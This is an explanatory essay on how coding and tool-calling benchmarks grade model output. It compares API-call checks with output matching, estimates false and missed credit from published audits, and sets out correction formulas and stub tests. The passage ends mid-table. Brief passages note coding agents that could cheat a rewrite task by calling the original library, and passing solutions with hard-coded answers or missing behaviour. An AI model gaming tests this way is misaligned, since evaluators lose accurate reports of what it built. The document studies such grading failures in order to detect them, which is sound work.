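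| Redundancy: an unnecessary call or argument | `initialize()` after `loadNow()`, which has already done the job | 6.4% |

The reviewers judged the remaining 32.5% acceptable, so the exact match had denied those answers credit that they deserved.

Checking the function's name catches the first two examples, but catching the third requires checking the arguments. An API check that looks only for required calls never rejects a solution for making extra ones. That is often the right verdict, since many extra calls are harmless, but some change the answer. For example, adding `.head(1)` to the reference solution for the sales task keeps both required calls but drops South from the result.

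### Code that uses a new API but doesn't run

Researchers can estimate the share of false credit more easily when they run the programs that made the right API call. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 270 recent changes to popular Python libraries. In 45 cases the library had deprecated or removed a function and recommended another, in 128 it had modified a function, and in 97 it had added one. Eleven models wrote a short program to demonstrate each change, given either a brief description of the change or that description and the full documentation.

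The researchers first measured adoption, meaning whether a program made any attempt to use the new or changed API. They then ran the programs that had adopted it with the library version that introduced the change.

| What the model received | Adopted the API | Ran, among programs that adopted it | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 74.6% | 42.6% | About a third |
| Description and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% | About 60% |

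Even when the models had the documentation, about a third of the programs that adopted the API crashed. An API check that passed every program that adopted the API would have passed these too. The share is larger than in the Gorilla sample, where at least 8% of the passing programs failed to run.

A typical API check would probably do somewhat better than this. Ashik and colleagues used an LLM to judge adoption, and it counted partial attempts, including calls with the wrong arguments. Its verdicts agreed with human ones 91.4% of the time. They also used an LLM to classify the 781 failures that remained when models had documentation and instructions to reason first and check their work afterwards. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and a checker could catch many of them by comparing the call with the function's signature. Another 47.9% were unrelated to the API change. Many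 of those were syntax errors, which stop a checker from parsing the program.

Other mistakes would pass even a careful check. One program by GPT-4o mini used valid parameter names when it called `cubature`, SciPy's new function for calculating integrals, but it set `rule='genz-malek'` instead of `genz-malik`. A checker could catch this only with a list of permitted values. About 16% of the failures came from false assumptions about how the API behaves, such as calling a method that the returned object doesn't have. These are hard to detect without running the code.

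The true share of false credit under a loose check could be higher than a third, because the researchers didn't compare outputs, and a program that runs can still give the wrong answer. But they chose old models, because those models' training data ended before the libraries changed. Current models probably write code that runs more often.

### Why a metric can rank models but misjudge programs

A grader can be unreliable for single programs even if its scores rise and fall with pass rates, a correlation that evaluators sometimes use to defend an imperfect grader. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) compared pass@1 with several measures of similarity to the reference solution. Its benchmark, RepoExec, has 355 tasks in which a model writes a function for an existing software project. CodeBLEU had the strongest correlation with pass@1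 across models, at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. But the CodeBLEU scores of individual correct and incorrect solutions overlapped considerably.

Both findings can be true because averaging over many programs hides the errors on each one. Suppose a model writes correct code for a share c of tasks. A grader rejects a share m of the correct programs and passes a share f of the wrong ones. The model's score is then

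(1 − m)c + f(1 − c) = f + (1 − m − f)c

If m is 10% and f is 40%, a model that gets 40% of tasks right scores 60%, and one that gets 60% right scores 70%. The grader would rank any number of models correctly, because the score always rises with c. But 40% of the first model's passing programs are wrong (24 of every 60).

The ranking holds only if m and f are roughly the same for every model. If a third model gets 30% of tasks right but 70% of its wrong programs pass, it scores 76% and comes first. This could happen with an API check if one model tends to make the right calls and then mishandle the results.

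Ashik and colleagues' results include a similar reversal. When given documentation for functions that a library had modified, CodeLlama-13B adopted the change in 93% of programs and the smaller CodeLlama-7B in 89%, so the larger model was slightly better by that measure. But of the programs that adopted the change, only 14% of the larger model's ran, compared with 60% of the smaller model's.

Checking for expected calls can also give a different order from running tests. Le Hai and colleagues measured the share of expected dependencies that appeared in each solution. A dependency here is a function, class or variable that the original code takes from elsewhere in the project. These are the results when models saw the full code of the dependencies, without special instructions:

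| Model | Expected dependencies used | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.4% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | 42.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B-Python | 62.3% | 38.7% |

Of these four models, GPT-4o used the most dependencies and passed the fewest tasks. The researchers found that some models called dependencies incorrectly or wrote needlessly complicated code around them, while others got the right answer by writing their own versions of functions the project already had.

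The first column is an average share of names used, so the difference between the two columns isn't a rate of false credit. A solution can score well without using every dependency, and a name counts even if the program never calls it. The tests may also be too strict. Their expected outputs come from the original function, so a solution that handled an unspecified case differently would fail.

### Correct calls that differ from the reference

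API checks can also fail correct programs that use an alternative function or write the arguments in an equivalent way. Zhuo and colleagues judged 17% to 43% of the sampled failures acceptable, depending on the model, the language and the hidden element, which gives an idea of how often this happens. The acceptable answers included cases where several methods would serve the same purpose, such as different ways of writing to a log.

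The share of correct answers that the exact match rejected is lower, because most correct answers did match. It can be estimated by assuming that every exact match was correct. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the estimates are:

| Hidden element | Exact matches | Acceptable among the rest | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python method name | 85.4% | 32.5% | 5% |
| Python arguments | 80.2% | 34.4% | 8% |
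| Java method name | 61.2% | 30.5% | 16% |
| Java arguments | 63.5% | 43.0% | 20% |

In Python, 14.6% of the method names didn't match, but about a third of those were acceptable. These acceptable mismatches made up 4.7% of all answers and 5% of the correct ones (90.1% of all answers were correct).

The strictest kind of API check requires an exact match with one reference. A check that allows any call from a list of acceptable ones should reject fewer correct answers. The reviewers also judged short pieces of code without running them, so they may have accepted some that would fail in the full program.

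Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) tested BFCL's more forgiving checker in *Switchcraft*. They were building a router, a program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to answer it correctly, and needed to know which models' tool calls were right. BFCL's AST checker rejected many good calls on other datasets, so they wrote a new one. The table compares the two checkers on the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat. Its counts of missed and false credit assume that the new checker is right.

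| Dataset | Answers | Passed by BFCL's checker | Passed by the new checker | Missed credit | False credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | 2,351 | 84.1% | 86.7% | 67 | 6 |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 44.0% | 88.5% | 37,277 | 2 |
| CONFETTI | 506 | 0.0% | 53.2% | 269 | 0 |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.4% | 82.3% | 39,302 | 323 |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.7% | 86.5% | 2,531 | 139 |
| All | 155,611 | 35.1% | 85.8% | 79,446 | 470 |

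On its own benchmark, BFCL's checker rejected about 3% of the answers that the new checker accepted. Over all five datasets it rejected 59%, but much of that comes from using the checker on data it wasn't designed for. For instance, it doesn't recognise `object`, a standard type for arguments that contain other named values, so it stops with an error and fails the answer, even if the answer is identical to the reference.

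Agarwal and colleagues describe several causes of missed credit:

| Cause | Model's answer | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Order of a list | `["haunted house", "mystery"]` | `["mystery", "haunted house"]` |
| Default value left out | `limit=50` | `limit=50, page=0`, where 0 is the documented default |
| Format of a string | `"15 June"` | `"15th June"` |
| Nested values | Login details for two services, grouped in one argument | The same details |
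| List of lists | Three lists of numbers to compare | The same lists, which the checker treats as three alternative answers |

The new checker probably also gives some false credit. It ignores the order of simple lists, which is reasonable for search keywords but wrong for a pair of coordinates or the stops on a route. It treats the time `1990-05-15T00:00:00` as equal to the same time with a final `Z`, which marks Coordinated Universal Time. The difference hardly matters for a date of birth, but it could move an appointment by several hours. The checker can also accept two longer strings that don't match if a small language model rates them as similar enough. The researchers tested the checker with unit tests, manual reviews and an LLM judge, but didn't report how often it was wrong.

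The order of the calls raises the same problem. Three calls that calculate the sales tax on purchases in three cities can come in any order, but a call that opens a folder must come before the call that reads a file in it. For one further dataset, in which many calls change files or send messages, Agarwal and colleagues therefore used a version of the checker that compares calls in sequence.

The reference calls can be wrong. When the researchers reviewed CONFETTI's 506 entries, they corrected 71 references (14%). In one, the user asked for the balance of a savings account, but the reference call used the number of the current account. A model that made the correct call would have failed. The researchers also clarified 86 requests, nearly all of which gave a date without the year that the reference expected.

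### An audit of four tool-calling benchmarks

Comparing two checkers can't reveal mistakes that both make. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) instead compared graders' verdicts with those of three human experts, who reviewed 496 tasks from four benchmarks. They read the user's request, the model's calls, the results and the final reply, and decided whether the model had done what the user wanted. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task.

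| Benchmark | What the grader uses | Tasks | Disagreements with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | AST checks and the state of a simulator | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| τ²-Bench Retail | The state of a database and the text of replies | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | An LLM judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | An LLM judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
| All | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

The 20% for BFCL v4 covers two grading methods, so it is not the error rate of the AST checker alone. BFCL uses the AST checker mainly for tasks that need one reply. In its multi-turn tasks, the model works in a simulated environment, such as a file system or a travel booking service. The grader runs the model's calls and compares the simulator's final state with the state that the reference calls produce. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report separate error rates for the two methods.

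In one set of 50 multi-turn tasks, the grader marked 25 as failed, 20 because the final state differed from the reference and five because the model gave an empty reply. Some of the 20 were real failures, in which the model had left out a required action. In others, the states differed only in punctuation or in details irrelevant to the request. The grader had also compared whole objects when only a few of their fields mattered. Strict output matching can also fail correct work over irrelevant differences, but it compares return values instead of a simulator's state.

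The AST checker may therefore account for a small part of the 40 disagreements. On single-turn tasks, it disagreed with Agarwal and colleagues' checker on 73 of 2,351 answers (3%). But that comparison used an earlier version of BFCL and a different model, and two AST checkers that use the same faulty reference will agree on the wrong verdict.

Comparing states also gives credit to a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it, whereas comparing calls can reject its work. When Agarwal and colleagues ran eight models on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, between 12% and 45% of each model's correct turns included at least one failed call. A checker that required the same number of calls as the reference, as BFCL's AST checker does, would have rejected any of those turns in which the failed call was an extra one.

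The audit separates missed credit from false credit only for τ²-Bench Retail, where the grader denied deserved credit in eight tasks and gave undeserved credit in three. In one of the eight, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The model made all five expected calls, so an API check would have passed it. It also left the database in the right state and correctly answered $708, but the grader failed it because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

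In one of the three cases of false credit, a user asked to return two orders. The model transferred the user to a human agent and never called the return function. The benchmark expected the database to stay unchanged, so the model passed. An API check that required the return call would have failed it. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't explain why the benchmark expected no change. If the shop's rules didn't allow the return, the pass was correct.

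The two benchmarks that used an LLM as the judge still had error rates of 13.5% and 30.5%. Across 23 runs of LiveMCPBench with the same model and settings, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this variation came from the model, which produced new answers on each run, and the rest came from the judge, which wrote new marking criteria for every task each time.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also built a grader, Tool-Veritas, which checks only specified facts about the final state, such as whether a calendar contains the right event. An LLM judges qualities like clarity but can't overrule a failed check. The grader agreed with experts on 401 of 420 answers (95.5%), and in all 19 disagreements it withheld credit that the experts gave. The researchers wrote both the grader and its tasks, so it may be less accurate on other tasks. They also audited only one model on each of the other benchmarks,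 and a model that behaves differently could expose different grading errors.

Tool calls are also easier to grade than whole programs, since there is no surrounding code to go wrong. The 3% disagreement on BFCL's single-turn tasks is therefore a poor guide to data science code, where an API check would probably pass incorrect programs much more often.

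## How can an evaluator measure how much of the credit is deserved?

An evaluator can measure an API check's false credit by having people review some of the programs it passes. The most useful ones to review are those that fail the strict output match, because they account for most of the gap between the two scores. If there are too many to review, the evaluator can take a random sample and scale up the result.

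### Auditing a random sample

Suppose models X and Y each attempt 200 tasks. Assume for now that every program that passes the strict match is correct and every program that fails both graders is wrong. The remaining programs are API-only passes, which pass the API check but fail the strict match. Reviewers judge 25 randomly chosen API-only passes from each model.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
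| Strict passes | 90 | 85 |
| API-only passes | 50 | 40 |
| Correct programs among the 25 audited | 10 (40%) | 20 (80%) |
| Estimated correct API-only passes | 20 | 32 |
| Score with strict passes only | 45% | 42.5% |
| Score with full API credit | 70% | 62.5% |
| Audited estimate | 55% | 58.5% |
| 95% interval for the estimate | 51% to 60% | 55% to 61% |

For model X, 40% of the 50 API-only passes is 20 programs. Adding these to the 90 strict passes gives 110 out of 200, or 55%. For model Y, 80% of 40 is 32, and adding the 85 strict passes gives 117 out of 200, or 58.5%. Model Y is therefore ahead after the audit, although model X is ahead on both automatic scores.

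The audit doesn't settle which model is better, though. The intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula for a proportion, overlap. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Model Y leads by 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 9. The reviewers saw at least half of each group, and accounting for that narrows the interval, but it still includes zero.

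Reviewing the other 40 API-only passes would remove the sampling error and establish which model did better on these 200 tasks. This would take a little over seven hours at 11 minutes each, the average in Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit of tool-calling benchmarks. A prediction of either model's score on new tasks of the same kind would still have a margin of error of about seven points either way, because 200 tasks is a small sample.

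The sample must be random. If reviewers choose the shortest programs because they are quick to read, the sample will probably contain too many correct ones. Reviewers should also not know which model wrote a program. They should run each program on new data as well as read it, because a mistake like candidate B's shows up only on some tables.

Neither of the starting assumptions is safe. Candidate C fails both graders and is correct, and a strict match can pass a wrong program if the tests are weak. If 10% of the programs that fail both graders were correct, model X would gain 3 points and model Y 3.75. If 10% of the strict passes were wrong, each model would lose more than 4 points. The evaluator can allow for this by sampling all three groups:

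score = (S·s + A·a + R·r) / N

S, A and R are the numbers of strict passes, API-only passes and remaining programs, and N is their total. The shares that reviewers find correct in each group are s, a and r. In the example, s is 1 and r is 0.

### Correcting a score with known error rates

Auditing every new model takes time. An evaluator who already knows a grader's error rates can correct its scores with a formula instead.

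As before, m is the share of correct programs that fail and f is the share of wrong programs that pass. If p is the true share of correct programs, the earlier formula for a model's score gives the share q that the grader passes:

q = f + (1 − m − f)p

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by 1 − m − f gives

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

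In the example, the audit implies that model X wrote 90 wrong programs, 30 of which passed the API check, so f is 33.3%. Under the starting assumptions, m is zero. The formula therefore corrects model X's 70% to (0.7 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 55%, which matches the audited estimate.

In the formula, f is the share of wrong programs that pass, which is easy to confuse with the share of passes that are wrong. Model X has 90 wrong programs, and 30 of them pass, so f is 33%. Those 30 are 21% of its 140 passes.

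The formula also magnifies errors. If m is 10% and f is 40%, the divisor is 0.5, so a one-point error in q becomes a two-point error in p. If m and f add up to 100%, the grader passes correct and wrong programs equally often, and its score gives no information about p. The formula can even give an impossible result. With m at 10% and f at 40%, a score of 30% gives a p of −20%, which suggests that those rates don't apply to that model's programs.

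The most serious problem arises when f differs between models. Suppose the evaluator combines the two audits and uses one rate for both models. In the two audits, 38 of the 173 wrong programs passed the API check, so the combined f is 22%.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score with full API credit | 70% | 62.5% |
| The model's own f | 33.3% | 9.6% |
| Corrected with its own f | 55% | 58.5% |
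| Corrected with the shared f of 22% | 61.6% | 51.9% |

With the shared rate, model X is ahead by almost ten points. A shared correction cannot change a ranking, because it applies the same subtraction and division to every score. The evaluator has to audit some programs from each model to detect a difference in f between models.

### Why passing the reference solution proves little

Evaluators can also test the grader before any model uses the benchmark, usually by running the reference solution and confirming that it passes. This catches a grader that crashes or rejects everything, but not one that passes every program (a false-credit rate of 100%) or one that accepts only the reference solution (a missed-credit rate close to 100%).

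The reference solution is also not an independent test if it produced the expected outputs, as happened in ReviveBench.

Testing the grader on more programs puts tighter limits on its error rates. If n randomly chosen correct programs all pass, the 95% upper limit on m, the share of correct programs that the grader fails, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is 95% for one program, 14% for 20 and 5% for 59. If n randomly chosen wrong programs all fail, the same formula gives the upper limit on f, the share of wrong programs that the grader passes. Liu and colleagues required GPT-5-mini to pass each NovelAPIBench task, but that adds only one program per task to the reference.

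### Known correct and known wrong programs

A better test uses two sets of controls: correct programs that differ from the reference, and programs with known mistakes. For the sales task, the correct set could include candidates A and C and the one-line `pivot_table` solution. The wrong set could include B, D, and a program that swaps the two regions' averages.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why a grader needs both. The researchers wanted to train models to write faster programs, so they first needed tests that would reliably reject wrong ones. They started with DeepMind Code Contests, a collection of about 12,000 programming contest problems with correct and incorrect human submissions. An LLM wrote code to generate new test inputs. The researchers ran several correct programs on each input and accepted an output as the expected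 answer if at least two programs produced it.

They tried the new tests on 257 problems:

| | Original tests | Original and new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that passed | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Correct programs that passed | 99.99% | 89.98% |
| Problems where over 5% of wrong programs passed | 81 | 27 |

The larger set of tests cut false credit for wrong programs by about three-quarters, but 10% of the supposedly correct programs now failed. If all of those programs were really correct, a model that gets half its programs right would score about 54% on the original tests and 46% on the larger set, so the larger set would be no more accurate overall.

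Chambon and colleagues had already removed the "correct" programs that failed the original tests, so the 99.99% figure is not evidence that those tests were fair. Some of the new failures were deserved. On one problem, the researchers read the code and found that a valid new test had exposed real bugs in programs labeled "correct". On others, the new inputs were too large to process in time or broke the rules of the problem, so the tests were at fault.

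The effect varied widely between problems. On one, the share of wrong programs that passed fell from 62% to 7%, while 95.5% of the correct programs still passed. On another, that share fell from 41% to 3%, but only 25% of the correct programs still passed.

The researchers therefore discarded a new test if more than 20% of the correct programs ran out of time on it, but they removed at most a quarter of each problem's new tests. They dropped a problem if more than 25% of its correct programs still failed or more than 5% of its wrong programs passed. They acknowledge that strict filtering could leave mostly easy problems, because hard ones tend to have more mistakes near the borderline.

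### Replacing the API with a stub

A stub is a function that replaces a real one but does none of its work. If a test still passes when a stub replaces the API, the test provides no evidence that the API did anything useful.

For the sales task, an evaluator could replace `mean` with a stub that returns zero for every region, then run the reference solution against three assertions, the individual conditions that a test checks:

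```python
assert len(result) == 2             # passes with the stub
assert set(result.index) == {"North", "South"}  # passes with the stub
assert result["North"] == 15        # fails with the stub
```

The evaluator should not count the first two assertions as evidence that the program calculated the averages, although they may still be useful for checking the output form. The third depends on `mean`, so the evaluator can keep it. But an assertion that fails with a stub may still be too loose. For example, `result["North"] > 0` fails with the stub, but candidate B passes it even though its average for North is 20 instead of 15.

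*Building to the Test* (2026) used this technique on software written by coding agents. The software included a library for interactive tables and a demo that was supposed to use it. The researchers disabled one of the library's methods, left its name and parameters unchanged so the code would still compile, and reran the tests on the demo.

In one control, the method set the width of a column. With the stub in place, the number of passing tests fell from 29 to 17, which showed that the demo used the library. In two controls that involved keyboard navigation, the number fell from 34 to 19 and from 34 to 27. In twelve other cases, the demo passed the same tests whether or not the library's method worked, so those passes didn't show that the agent had built a working library.

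An evaluator can't use a stub to determine whether a candidate should have used the API. Candidate C never calls `mean`, so it would pass every assertion with or without the stub.

### Trying to fool the checker

Evaluators may not think of the right control programs, so some researchers have LLMs search for them. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) did this for the checkers of programming contest problems that have several valid answers.

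For each problem, an LLM agent writes a small input and two outputs. One output is wrong but looks plausible, and the other is correct but may differ from the reference. If the checker accepts the wrong output or rejects the correct one, the agent rewrites the checker and tries again. It stops when it has failed to find a mistake in the checker a set number of times in a row.

The agent could be wrong about which output is correct, so Shi and colleagues keep the inputs simple, require a step-by-step derivation of the answer and have a second LLM review it. People wrote or repaired the grading tools in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems whose answers are also hard to check.

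In one problem, a program must split a phone number into groups of two or three digits separated by hyphens. For 1234, the right output is `12-34`. The original checker deletes spaces before it looks at the groups, so it also accepts `1 2-34`, even though the output may contain only digits and hyphens. The new checker examines every character.

Shi and colleagues also removed test inputs that broke the rules of the problems, and had the agent write new inputs to make particular wrong programs fail. They report the share of correct programs that pass and the share of wrong programs that fail, which are 1 − m and 1 − f. On 1,000 problems that need their own checkers, the error rates changed as follows:

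| Stage | Missed credit (m) | False credit (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests and checkers | 4.7% | 17.8% |
| After removing invalid inputs | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| After repairing the checkers | 3.4% | 16.0% |
| After adding the new inputs | 3.6% | 4.0% |

Repairing the checkers reduced both kinds of error, but most of the fall in false credit came from better inputs. The final 4% is probably too low for other programs, because the agent designed its inputs to break specific ones. Removing invalid inputs slightly increased false credit, because a few wrong programs had failed only on those inputs.

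When the researchers regraded several models, Gemini-3.0-Flash fell from 78.6% to 76.5% and GPT-5-Mini from 78.4% to 76.7%, so the two swapped places. The gap was only 0.2 points each time, which is too small to show that either model is better.

The regraded scores suggest that the false-credit rate f can vary between models. If they are accurate, the original tests passed 9.2% of the wrong programs DeepSeek V3.2 wrote with its reasoning mode on, but 5.5% of those it wrote with the mode off. Using a single rate for both would have overcorrected one score and undercorrected the other.

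An evaluator could attack an API check in the same way. An LLM could write programs that make the required calls but return wrong averages, and others that return the right averages through calls the checker doesn't recognise.

### TestJack's audit of passing solutions

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, looked for false credit in five benchmarks where AI agents carry out software engineering tasks. They audited 4,487 solutions that had passed, all by recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For each solution, the audit works as follows:

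1. An LLM agent lists the requirements in the instructions and notes which ones the benchmark's tests cover.
2. It examines the solution for missing behaviour, hard-coded answers and other faults.
3. It writes a test for each suspected fault. The test must fail on the solution and pass on the reference solution.
4. A second agent rejects any test that asks for something the instructions don't require.

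A solution loses its credit if it fails any of the remaining tests. The reference solution shows that a test can be passed, but the instructions determine what a test may require. Without the fourth step, the audit would penalise solutions for differing from the reference in ways that don't matter.

In one task, a music server had to store the paths of album images in its database. A solution by GPT-5.6 passed although it never created the database column for them. The benchmark ran only one test, which checked that the program had found the file `cover.jpg`. The project's existing tests would have caught the mistake, but the benchmark didn't run them.

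Yao and colleagues found such faults in 1,545 of the 4,487 solutions (34.4%). The last column below follows from their counts if every solution that failed the original tests was wrong.

| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Lost their credit | Score before | Score after | Implied f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% | 26.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% | 25.0% |
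| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% | 22.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% | 23.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% | 23.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% | 26.1% |

The implied false-credit rate, meaning the share of wrong solutions that passed, is roughly a quarter on every benchmark. Only 7.6% of passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified lost their credit, a much smaller share than on DeepSWE, mainly because the model tested on it wrote fewer wrong solutions. The difference is therefore little evidence that SWE-bench Verified has better tests.

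The corrected scores may be too low, because the audit only removes credit and doesn't check for correct solutions that the original tests rejected. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct solutions. The verdicts also depend on how LLM agents read the instructions.

Ambiguous instructions make that reading harder. In a task about monitoring websites, the program had to report a site as recovered after two successful checks. The reference solution reset its success count to zero before reporting, while all seven audited solutions reported a count of two. The instructions allowed either. If most models miss a requirement that the instructions only imply, Yao and colleagues blame the instructions and let the solutions keep their credit. They acknowledge that, under this rule, solutions can also keep credit despite a mistake that most models share.

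A cheaper method adds some tests for each task, audits up to three randomly chosen solutions and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, it cost $4,037, about 15% of the price of the full audit, and caught 72.4% of the solutions that the full audit had rejected. But the full audit had accepted about half of the solutions that the cheaper method rejected. This is partly because the cheaper method doesn't review each failure separately, so every solution to a task can fail because of one test based on an ambiguous instruction.

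An evaluator who needs only an overall score could instead run the full audit on a random sample of solutions. The audit costs about $9 per solution, so auditing 400 would cost around $3,600. This would estimate the share of undeserved passes to within about five percentage points, not counting any mistakes by the auditing agents.

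## When is credit for the right API calls justified?

Whether credit for the right API calls is justified depends on what the evaluator claims the score measures. Candidate D makes the right pandas calls but returns an empty dictionary. Passing it is reasonable if the score is meant to measure how well a model knows pandas, but not if it is meant to measure how many programs work. The table shows which of the four candidates support each of four possible claims about the sales task.

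| Claim | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can write the pandas calls for a grouped mean | Yes | Yes | No evidence | Yes |
| The program finds the right averages, in any form | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The program finds the right averages with pandas' grouping functions | Yes | No | No | No |
| The program returns the right averages as a Series | No | No | No | No |

An API check passes A, B and D, which is correct only for the first claim.

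### The case for credit

If the evaluator wants to know whether a model can use an API, the calls are the best evidence. Candidate B's mistake is the extra filter, which has nothing to do with `groupby` or `mean`. An output test would fail B and understate how well the model can use those two functions. This is the reasoning behind NovelAPIBench, which grades the use of new functions.

Output tests also miss outdated API use. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested models on PETSc, a library for large scientific calculations. The models often wrote programs that gave the right answer but handled errors with `CHKERRQ`, which PETSc deprecated in 2022 in favour of `PetscCall`.

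Even for the first claim, D is weaker evidence than A, because a programmer who knows what `mean` is for rarely discards its result. An evaluator measuring knowledge of an API can therefore reasonably require the program to use what the call returns.

A second argument for credit is that the instructions may leave the output form open, but this justifies API credit only when nobody can write a workable comparison of the outputs. When the form is open, candidate A deserves a pass. An API check passes it, but so does a normalised comparison, which also grades B, C and D correctly.

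Sometimes nobody can check the exact output, because it is random, takes too much computation to produce or takes effect in an outside system. Random outputs are often the easiest to handle, since the evaluator can fix the random seed or compare only properties that don't vary. If the program needs too much computation, a smaller input may be enough. If neither works, an API check may be the only automatic test available, but it can't distinguish A from B or D any better than before. The evaluator should then report that the program made the right calls, without counting it as a working program.

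Programs that act on outside systems make a much better case. Suppose the sales task were to send the averages to head office through a web service, and each candidate ended with this line:

```python
send_report(result)
```

A grader can intercept the request and compare the averages in it with the correct ones. B sends 20 for North and D sends an empty report, so both fail. A and C send the right averages, so both pass if the grader ignores the container. The check works here because the required call comes last and its arguments contain the answer. `groupby` and `mean` come earlier, and the code can go wrong in many ways before or after them.

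### The case against credit

If the instructions ask for a Series, API credit for candidate A is false credit. The form can also matter when the instructions don't mention it, if other code uses the result. Suppose the next line of the user's program is:

```python
print("North:", result["North"])
```

This line prints the right average with the reference solution's Series and with candidate C's dictionary. It crashes with candidate A's DataFrame, which has columns called `region` and `sales` but none called `North`. A and C both contain the right averages, but the API check fails C and passes A, even though the user's program crashes with A's output.

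Real software has the same problem. *T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewritten machine-learning program that returns a plain array where the original returned an object with named fields. A test that flattened both outputs would get the same numbers, but code that expected the named fields would fail. In such cases the evaluator should run the code that uses the result, or state the required form in the instructions.

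The most common objection is that people will misread the score. Most readers take pass@1 on a coding benchmark to mean the share of programs that work. For the four candidates, that share is 50%, but the API check gives 75%. A footnote about the grading rule is unlikely to help much once the score appears in a league table beside scores from output tests.

### Three benchmarks, three choices

ARBench takes the opposite approach to API credit and fails programs for calling a high-level function. Liu, Ma and colleagues, in *ARBench*, want to know whether models understand machine-learning algorithms, so a call to a library that already contains the algorithm would defeat the purpose. One of the 300 tasks is to fit a straight line to data with the formula

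θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs, y the observed values and θ the line's coefficients. A program may do the matrix arithmetic with NumPy, but it may not use `LinearRegression` from the scikit-learn library. The grader replaces forbidden import statements with permitted ones, so a program that relies on a forbidden library fails its tests. It then compares outputs within a numerical tolerance.

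If the sales task similarly banned pandas' grouping functions, only candidate C would pass. But banning whole libraries can leave other shortcuts open. For example, NumPy's `lstsq` function solves the line-fitting problem in one call.

The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 66.3% of the tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that models do well with high-level APIs but struggle without them. But their leaderboard gives scores only with the ban, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the ban and how much from the tasks.

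For the PETSc benchmark, correct API usage is necessary but not sufficient. A program must pass four gates before the grader scores its numerical accuracy:

1. It compiles.
2. It runs to the end without crashing.
3. It has no memory errors.
4. It follows basic PETSc rules, such as starting and closing the library properly and using its public header files.

A program that fails any gate scores zero. An API check used as a gate can only take credit away, so it can't cause false credit. It can still cause missed credit. For example, a gate that required `groupby` would fail candidate C.

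Three models each attempted six problems three times, which gave 54 programs. Of these, 25 failed a gate because they either crashed or didn't compile. The other 29 ran and passed the API gate, so that gate didn't change any scores. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the API gate would catch bad API use in a program that runs. The outdated error handling wasn't enough to fail the gate, but it lowered the programs' scores at a later stage.

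T2J-Bench settles whether two programs are equivalent by running them. Its 63 tasks ask a coding agent to rewrite software from PyTorch for JAX, another machine-learning library. Matching the original's calls would make no sense, because a correct rewrite contains no PyTorch calls at all. An agent could even cheat by calling PyTorch from inside the new program, which would produce the right numbers without a real rewrite. The grader therefore runs the program on a machine without PyTorch or an internet connection. It compares the results with outputs that Feng and colleagues recorded from the original. The score is

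R = s_spec × (0.5 · s_num + 0.5 · s_beh)

The first factor, s_spec, is the share of structural checks the program passes. These include whether it has the required files and interfaces and whether it works without PyTorch. The second, s_num, measures how close its numbers are in single calculations, and the third, s_beh, does the same for longer runs, such as training a model. Some of the structural checks read the source code, but, as in the PETSc benchmark, they can only reduce the score.

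| | Structure | Single calculations | Longer runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 standard agent set-ups | 0.927 | 0.670 | 0.741 | 0.676 |
| Reference JAX solution | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.980 |

The programs from the best set-up usually had the right structure, but their numerical results were much less reliable. Grading only structure would have made the problem look nearly solved.

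DS-1000 requires particular API calls partly to reject slow loops, but a benchmark can also time the code directly, as T2J-Bench does. A long run scores zero on T2J-Bench's timing check if it takes more than roughly twice as long as the original. Under a time limit, a loop like candidate C would pass on a small table and fail on one large enough for speed to matter.

### One score, a weighted score or separate columns

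An evaluator who checks both calls and outputs can report the results in several ways. The table applies three of them to the four candidates. Under the merged score, a program passes if it meets either the strict output match or the API check. The weighted score gives half a point for the calls and half for the right averages.

| Way of reporting | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
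| Merged score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
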